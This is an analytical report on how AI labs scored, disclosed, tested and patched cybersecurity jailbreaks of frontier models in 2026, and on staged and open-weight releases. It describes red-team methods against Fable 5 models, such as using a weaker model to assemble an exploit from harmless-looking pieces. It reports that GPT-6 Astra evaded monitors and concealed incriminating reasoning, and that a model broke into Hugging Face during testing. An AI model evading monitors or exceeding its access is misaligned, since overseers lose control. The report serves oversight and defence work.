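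A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria, starting with capability gain. If that score is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total of the four scores sets a minimum level. The reviewer may not lower that level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix will take a long time, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

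The last column of this table is our own reading of the June case, not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take an attacker further beyond existing tools, especially if they speed up experts | Zero: weaker public models could give the same answers |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack | Low to medium: several flaws, but only one exploit demonstration |
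| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and less skill with AI models to produce a working attack | Medium: the prompts took little skill, but most of the results were flaws rather than exploits |
| Discoverability | An attacker can find or obtain the technique more easily | High: the technique was simple, and the press soon described it |

On this reading, the bypass was CJS-0 despite its high score for discoverability. If the government was right that the bypass unlocked dangerous new abilities, the capability gain would be above zero, the other three scores would count too, and the rating could be much higher. Both sides could have used the scale to see that they needed to test whether the bypass unlocked such abilities, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute in June.

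Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

This scale uses a moving baseline, while some labs' capability thresholds use a fixed one, such as the tools of 2021. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking an answer that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But if every lab dismisses its own jailbreaks because other models give the same help, nobody fixes them. A score of zero also does not prove that the answers are harmless.

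Adding the scores could give the same total to a technique that is easy to find but helps attackers little and one that is hard to find but helps them a lot. Reviewers can correct this only by raising the second technique's rating.

Other proposals use different criteria. CNAS would also consider whether a jailbreak lasts for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic doesn't score this separately, although an attack that takes days needs a jailbreak that keeps working. An earlier system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which would help in deciding which other labs to warn.

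In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks, Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

No lab appears to have published a full rating of a real jailbreak on either scale. Anthropic reported that it had no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. That term may refer to the top level of its draft scale, but outsiders cannot check a rating without the scores behind it.

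### Who can report a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, researchers also gained a new way to report cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic said it was also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

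*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) praises the channel's terms. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other labs. But the channel pays nothing, and Anthropic has itself warned that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

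The rules are stricter for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties for them, but researchers have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants at either company may warn another lab whose model has the same weakness.

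Some secrecy is sensible because a working jailbreak for weapons questions could do harm before the lab fixes it, but that reason mostly disappears after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could always report to governments and other affected labs. This would protect the public about as well as stricter secrecy and make it harder for a lab to hide a slow response.

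Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, and it relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Users can flag a bad answer with these buttons but can't explain the method that produced it.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, and Gleave has a professional interest because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs. But a lab can't reliably fix such problems if it may never read the reports.

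Labs can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among the Forum's members to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the labs to publish how much they use the agreement. They also want an independent organization to receive reports, rate them by a common standard and notify every affected lab at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the center's process.

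### Patching, restricting or withdrawing a model

A patch doesn't affect most users, but it takes time to build. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build the June classifier. A lab can restrict a model faster by lowering an existing classifier's cutoff or sending a whole topic to a weaker model. It can also limit the topic to verified users, as the labs already do for some security work.

Before the June order, Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it built the new classifier. Programmers would have lost some help, but people using the model to write or translate would have noticed no change. After the order, rerouting those requests was no longer enough, because the government had restricted who could use the model rather than what they could use it for.

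Withdrawing a model also protects against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, but every user loses access, including companies that have built the model into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for programs that called Fable 5 automatically and to plan for the interruption. Withdrawal makes most sense when a jailbreak unlocks many dangerous abilities and the lab has no quick way to restrict them. On the public evidence, the June bypass was far from such a case.

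OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a general process for handling incidents. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then makes longer-term fixes and may review what it could have done better.

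OpenAI's framework covers many kinds of incidents, while Anthropic's draft scale covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks. But OpenAI's framework does not explain how the company sets severity or how quickly each level requires action. An outside researcher can therefore estimate how Anthropic might rate a finding but has much less information for estimating how OpenAI might rate it.

The two companies also make different promises about notifying governments. OpenAI reports incidents where the law requires it and considers whether other outside contact is advisable. Anthropic promised to notify the US government of any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. This gives officials more warning, but Anthropic still decides what counts as significant. CNAS instead proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each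 reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response.

In an executive order of June 2, the president told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government for testing up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed the testing framework by early August.

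The June case may make labs less willing to refuse. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". When asked in Congress how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his agency had tools to limit the spread of their models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic also wants a public process, set by law, that could block an unsafe release.

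## When do labs delay a release, limit it or publish the weights?

Withdrawing a model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, disrupts everyone who relies on it. A lab can make this less likely by releasing a model in stages and checking for problems at each one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names five kinds of deployment, from internal use to an open release. One is a controlled deployment, in which a small percentage of a product's users get the model before the rest.

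| Who can use the model | What the lab can see | What the lab can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff and AI agents | Whatever it chooses to monitor | It can stop the model or cut off its access to other systems |
| Selected partners | Most requests, depending on the data terms, from few enough users to follow closely | It can withdraw access, but partners keep the answers they already have |
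| Anyone with an account | Requests that reach its computers, though some contracts stop it from storing them | It can change the safeguards for everyone, close accounts or suspend the model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what users publish or report | It can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |

A model can cause harm while only the lab is using it. During OpenAI's own testing, a model broke into Hugging Face, and the company had not applied its monitoring to that model.

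A lab can restrict a generally available model to selected partners within hours, but it can't recall weights it has published. Meta therefore treats a move from closed to open release as a reason to update the model's published risk report.

### From GPT-2 to hosted models

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019 because it worried people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text. According to *Staged release*, a forum post about the practice, OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample text from all four sizes so that others could train software to detect such text before the largest model came out.

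Releasing the versions in stages gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse before it decided on the next one, but it could not take back any version it had released. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let selected developers use the model through an API. It argued that this made it easier to respond to misuse, and that it could not adjust access to an open model if harmful uses emerged. It dropped the waiting list for access in November 2021.

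Hosting changed what labs mean by a staged release. According to *Staged release*, a lab may now start by releasing a weaker version, limiting access to a small number of users, or leaving out some features, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples).

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be unusually capable, so it spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behavior before letting staff use it widely. It had never done this before. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model independently found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers.

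On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of these abilities. It gave access only to its Project Glasswing partners and required them to use the model only for cybersecurity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the project as a consortium for strengthening existing code against such models.

Anthropic says in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision against a general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the same document, it concludes that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision by comparing test results with the policy's thresholds.

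Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, with classifiers for hacking and biology. The delay therefore ended when Anthropic had safeguards it trusted, not when its partners finished repairing their software.

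### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra because of test results that arrived in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company could not rule out the Critical level after expert assessments and a few days of evaluations. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model. It also stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

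The evidence grew stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known Chrome flaws, where Mythos 5 had completed about two thirds of the steps. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

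When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, it judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could ask the model for defensive work, such as a security review of their code, but that OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cybersecurity functions from its first testers to verified defenders through Daybreak Blue.

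OpenAI also monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. But Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI says that Astra seldom tries to break rules unprompted. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

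### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google has made a short period of limited access part of its release process. On October 28, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only selected defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use it. Google wanted to collect feedback and adjust its guardrails before a broad release, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026).

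Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits access to its specialized cybersecurity models. It gives priority to organizations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and Google checks their security history and ethical record. Participants may give the models only to their own security teams, must track who uses them, and may not share or resell access.

Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), after a limited stage of 13 days. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, also spent 13 days in limited release, going to Fairwind partners on September 30 and to a wider public on October 13. The match suggests a fixed schedule more than a wait for particular results, though two cases are weak evidence.

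### What defenders can do with a head start

Google calls early access a "critical head start" for defenders. During that time, a partner can use the model to find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it. The public is safe from that flaw only after people install the fix, so the length of the head start matters.

As an invented example, suppose that partners find all the serious flaws on the first day and that users fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. Users would have fixed about 26% of the flaws after 13 days, and about 77% after nine weeks, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. In reality, partners keep finding flaws throughout the period, and owners of old industrial equipment may take years to install a fix.

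Fixes also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. According to Axios, Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. An organization that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks. While only vetted partners have such a model, fewer attackers can take advantage of that gap, so delaying wider release protects slow organizations even from public flaws.

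The other main reason to delay a release is that a lab can't take back an exploit or a method for making a pathogen once its model has given it to someone, whereas it can still release a withheld model later.

### The case for releasing sooner

Some faults appear only when the public uses a model. Mythos users worked without the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic could not learn from them how often Fable 5's classifiers would block ordinary programmers. Those false positives emerged after the public launch. The bypass reported by Amazon's researchers also emerged after the launch, although Anthropic had already tested the model internally and with outside attackers.

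In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post that gives one member's personal view. It argues that labs should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. During a delay, a lab can use its best model to help build a better one while outsiders still work with last year's. The public then has less time to understand and react to each advance, and a few companies hold more of the power.

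According to the post, how delaying a release affects misuse depends on the time horizon. Over weeks or months, holding back the first model that could help cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because a gradual release helps people understand the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, delay is likely to do harm. By then the worst threats may come from technologies that future AI systems invent, so a society's general experience with AI could matter more than any particular defense.

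According to the post, giving access to only a few partners misses most of these benefits. That seems too strong for cybersecurity, where a handful of companies maintain much of the most widely used software, and a fix by one of them can protect millions of people who never used the model. The claim is more convincing outside cybersecurity, because a teacher or a local official can't learn about AI from a model that only security teams can use.

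The post also considers the best version of the opposite strategy, in which labs always hold models back long enough for defenders to stay well ahead. This might prevent misuse for a while, but it would be expensive and need constant discipline. If a lab abandoned this strategy and released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared than after a series of smaller releases.

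The writer thought that models at Mythos's level posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training. But a cyberattack can be very serious without being a global catastrophe, so someone who gives more weight to attacks on hospitals or power grids could accept all the post's reasoning and still favor a few weeks' delay.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted differently by the post's standard. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before outsiders heard of the decision to withhold it. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its own work on Astra too. It continued smaller training runs but did not restart its largest one until August 28. Anthropic's November pause on general releases raises the same concern if the company keeps using stronger models internally.

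One objection to early release is that a public model helps competitors do their own AI research and lets them train on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage and suggests that labs could reduce it by blocking such work. Anthropic has tried this with Fable, which led to the dispute described earlier.

### How good are the other safeguards?

*Staged release* argues that a lab gains little by starting with a few users if it measures dangerous abilities reliably, leaves a margin for error, makes its models resist jailbreaks and monitors for misuse. If it does these things badly, a small release limits the damage. The post says staging probably didn't matter much at the time, because most new models were only slightly better than the last and none had shown dangerous abilities. But it also says no lab was doing all the other things well.

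Models have since reached the point at which the post expected staged release to become more important. Mythos Preview fits the post's reasoning well, because Anthropic had a model that could attack major operating systems and lacked safeguards it considered sufficient for a public release. Google's timing fits less well, because FAR.AI's testers had broken the safeguards of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro with few resources. Google may have improved its safeguards a lot for Gemini 4, but otherwise it would have needed a longer period of limited release than its competitors.

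How long a lab should wait depends partly on the share of serious harmful requests that its safeguards miss in real use. If that share is tiny, the lab can release the safeguarded model to the public while partners keep the unrestricted version, and delay adds little. It also depends on how fast partners' fixes reach users. If fixes for most important flaws reach users within two months, a two-month head start is worth much more than a 13-day one, while a third month adds less.

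The best release decision also depends on the subject. Defense is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, but *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that refusing dangerous biology requests hurts defenders less than refusing hacking requests does. This favors releasing a model that refuses dangerous biology requests over withholding it. Blocking hacking requests takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, so giving defenders early access matters more in cybersecurity.

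The evidence so far suggests that a delay makes most sense while a lab is building safeguards it can test. An open-ended delay is harder to justify, especially if attackers will soon get a similar model elsewhere, which depends largely on the developers who publish their weights.

### What changes with open weights

The safeguards a lab runs on its own servers don't apply to downloaded copies of its model. A company that hosts the model for others may add its own checks, but an attacker can choose another host. Users can also fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests with full answers until it stops refusing. Any lasting protection therefore has to come from limits on what the model can do.

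One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese lab Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so Moonshot removed only about a sixth of the increase. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a memory error in a large program has many of the skills needed to exploit one, even if it was never trained on hacking manuals.

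Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so the model had been available for 12 days before outsiders could download it. Such a period gives a developer a last chance to find serious problems and respond to them before the weights are public.

Filtering seems to work better in biology, where an attacker may need specific facts that a model cannot easily infer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents about dual-use biology. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of knowledge about biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

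The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier methods, which train a finished model to refuse or forget, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

One reason for caution is that these models were small, and a much larger one may be better at inferring what is missing from its training data. Another is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right papers, or who connects the model to a search engine, can get around part of the protection. A lab can use a classifier to check those papers and searches when it hosts the model, but not when an attacker runs an open model on their own computer.

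### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

Before publishing weights, a lab can itself fine-tune the model for harmful tasks and measure how well it performs them. Testing only the version it plans to release would badly understate the risk, because someone may remove that version's refusals within a day of publication.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which it had to break into a practice system. They then compared these versions with other models.

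Both versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 model, which was itself below the company's High threshold. Compared with open models already available for download, gpt-oss might have added slightly to biological abilities but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, but it gives only a lower bound on what outsiders could make the model do. The lab has a few weeks and its own researchers, while outsiders have unlimited time and can use training methods invented after the release. The comparison with existing models also gets easier to pass each time another developer publishes a stronger one. If every lab checks only that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can become very dangerous in small steps.

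Meta says it rates a model's risk by the most the model could do with the tools available in its planned setting. That is the right principle for an open release, where those tools include any that users might later connect to the model.

### Do open models make hosted safeguards pointless?

Blocking a request on a hosted model does little to stop an attacker who can download a model that does the same job. Such models already existed for some tasks in CyberDualEval and for the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

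But the best open models are still some months behind the best hosted ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the average gap at about three months. Such estimates describe general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be shorter or longer. Kimi's jump from 33% to 81% in one generation shows how quickly an open model can catch up on a particular skill.

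Three months is long enough to be useful, since users in the invented example above would have fixed about 88% of the known flaws by then. Hosted safeguards on a new model can therefore keep its most dangerous abilities from most attackers while defenders use those abilities. Open models lag even further behind the models that labs use only internally.

Blocking requests gives less protection as open models improve, so a lab should keep reviewing what it blocks. A block that made sense at launch may stop only requests that any attacker could send to a free model half a year later. Such a review might lead to changes like Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws.

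Safeguards on hosted models also affect how long the gap lasts, because a lab that detects and blocks distillation may slow the spread of the abilities it is trying to restrict.

Delays by a single lab have a similar limit. If an open model will match a withheld one in three months, withholding it for a year keeps comparable capabilities from attackers for only the first three. For the other nine, attackers can use the open model, and defenders outside the partner program have nothing better.

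## How much can outsiders verify?

How long a lab should hold a model back and how much it should block after release both depend on how well its safeguards work. To judge that, an outsider would want to know how much harmless use the lab blocks, how much harmful use it misses, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and how quickly it finds misuse. This table lists the closest public evidence for each lab.

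| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harmless use does it block? | Share of sessions with a fallback (under 5%), for Fable 5's launch only; percentage drops since then | "Only a small portion" of traffic, without a rate | Share of harmless test prompts that a research probe flagged |
| How much harmful use does it miss? | Share of harmful test examples flagged | Share of jailbreak test requests that Astra refused (91.5%) | Share of test attacks that the same probe missed |
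| How hard is a bypass? | Hours, attempts and results from outside testers | FAR.AI's test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held | FAR.AI's test, which broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300 |
| How quickly does it find misuse? | Dates for a few cases | A 30-minute target for alerts, but only for internal training and testing | No figure seems to be public |

Nobody can rank the three labs from these figures because the units differ too much. Google's numbers come from a research paper on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the classifiers on Google's current models may do better or worse.

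Outsiders can measure blocks fairly well on their own. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking group showed within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Missed misuse is much harder for outsiders to measure because successful attackers have no reason to report it.

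GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) reviews five practices against weapons and cyber misuse by non-state groups: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. It covers how developers use each practice, the evidence that it works, its limits, and research priorities. The public evidence is uneven. Researchers have tested data filtering in controlled experiments, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often its access program admits malicious applicants.

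*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's and Google's. The reviewers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results because these depend on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets. They saw similar practices at the other two labs. They also thought Anthropic had placed some worsening safety results beneath a reassuring headline.

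Published figures can also be easy to misread. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive topics sent through the API. But Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers that cause fallbacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often fallbacks would affect a programmer whose work triggers those classifiers.

### How hard people tried to break Fable 5

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The model's system card has more detail and also covers Anthropic's other outside tests.

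| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cybersecurity safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
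| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final cybersecurity safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

The 1,000 hours therefore mostly went into attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic used the same classifier for both models but a different probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it monitors. The 1,000 hours figure is also an estimate based on the number of attempts. It works out to one attempt every 36 seconds, so most attempts were probably quick variations rather than carefully planned attacks.

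Contestants also lacked some tools that a real attacker would have. They could not rewind a conversation after a block, and they could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Each model had its default safeguards. Fable 5 was clearly harder to break, but the tasks were mostly simple, so we can't infer from the 5% how often a real attack would succeed.

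The partner's result seems to conflict with that of the UK institute, which needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. The results probably differ because the partner used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could prepare for, while the institute developed its own. The partner's 0% is therefore good evidence that copying a known jailbreak from the internet would not work, but weak evidence that an expert with a few days to spare would fail.

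Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's testers made substantial progress in less time, although they could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. They were still improving their method when Fable 5 came out. The institute warned that its results were interim. It also warned that the time it needed could not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

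A test in which every attempt fails can't prove that no jailbreak exists. If each of the 2,000 private submissions had an independent 1 in 670 chance of working, all of them would still fail about 5% of the time. At those odds, an attacker who could automate tens of thousands of attempts would expect dozens of successes. Real attempts are not independent, which makes the problem worse, because one skilled person may find a method that everyone else missed and use it repeatedly.

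What a test shows also depends on the kind of jailbreak testers are looking for. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's bypass, reported days later, does not contradict this, because nobody has shown that it was universal.

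### Tests of newer models

Anthropic hired some of the same testers for Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for harmful information in 100 conversations and dual-use information in another 100. It got useful answers in two of the dual-use conversations and none of the harmful ones.

Trajectory Labs' partial successes are harder to interpret. In four of the ten sessions in which its testers split up the work, they got a working exploit by adding a second, weaker AI model. In three of those four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from harmless-looking material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, which is plausible for well-known flaws. But it reported no test in which the weaker model got the same tasks and the same amount of human help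 without Fable 5.1, so we don't know how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

Less seems to be public about attacks on Fable 5.2's safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses outside work such as a capabilities report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK institute's tests, which Anthropic included in its assessment of the model's own behavior. Anthropic also ran a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, though no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Such results help a lab decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but they do not show whether Fable 5.2's safeguards would stop a malicious biologist.

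Although OpenAI promised outside testing for Astra, no outside attack test of a GPT-6 model seems to be public in as much detail as the tests of Fable 5. CyberDualEval tested Astra independently, but it measured how the model handles direct requests, not how long the model withstands a determined attacker.

### How a lab could measure the misuse it misses

Since August, Anthropic has reported drops in the number of requests its classifiers block, but the number would also fall if the classifiers had simply become more lenient. To rule this out, a lab has to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful and harmless requests and publish each classifier's error rates on both kinds.

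Anthropic did part of this for Fable 5.1. It used two sets of real requests for help finding software flaws: requests involving compiled programs, which it wants to block, and requests involving source code, which it wants to allow. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5 did. On a separate collection of harmful cybersecurity examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score.

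These results are useful, but a test on which a classifier already gets the top score cannot show whether the next version is better. Anthropic also took the real requests from traffic that its own probes had picked out, then had an AI model grade them. Any new kind of attack that the probes missed could not appear in the test.

A lab could avoid this by checking traffic that its classifiers did not block, but a simple random sample would not work. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a lab's 10 million sessions were harmful, and the classifier missed five of them. If reviewers read 100,000 unblocked sessions at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

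The lab would do better to rank the unblocked sessions with a slower, more sensitive monitor, then have people read the most suspicious ones and a small random sample of the rest. Claude's self-assessment could help with the ranking.

With the lab's permission, outsiders could also send harmful test requests of known severity through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review flags. They could then count how many requests got through and measure how long the lab took to close each account. To use invented numbers, a lab might report that it blocked 480 of 500 test requests and closed half of the accounts that sent the other 20 within 36 hours. The testers would have to choose the requests carefully so that any that got through did not produce dangerous answers.

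### When the safeguards were switched off

A classifier's error rate applies only to the traffic it checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. No attack test of Fable would have found this gap.

The details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the models and had around 133 million exchanges with them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even people with basic technical skills who wanted to make a weapon.

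Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

This makes serious harm unlikely, but that conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having recognized the dangerous conversations, and staff read fewer than 8% of the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the original estimate had not considered these platforms. A few planted test requests might have revealed the problem on the first day.

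In a second incident, contractors got hold of an API key and used models they had not been assigned, including Mythos Preview, which they had access to without biology classifiers for about two weeks. An outside tip alerted Anthropic to the problem, and the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it or confirming it. The 90 minutes cover only the response, so the two weeks are a better indication of how quickly the company detected the problem.

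Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had disclosed anything comparable. Reporting failures can make a lab look worse than one that never checks for them. But the report is the company's own account, and its main threat models leave out cyberattacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that omission odd. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the report but has not done so.

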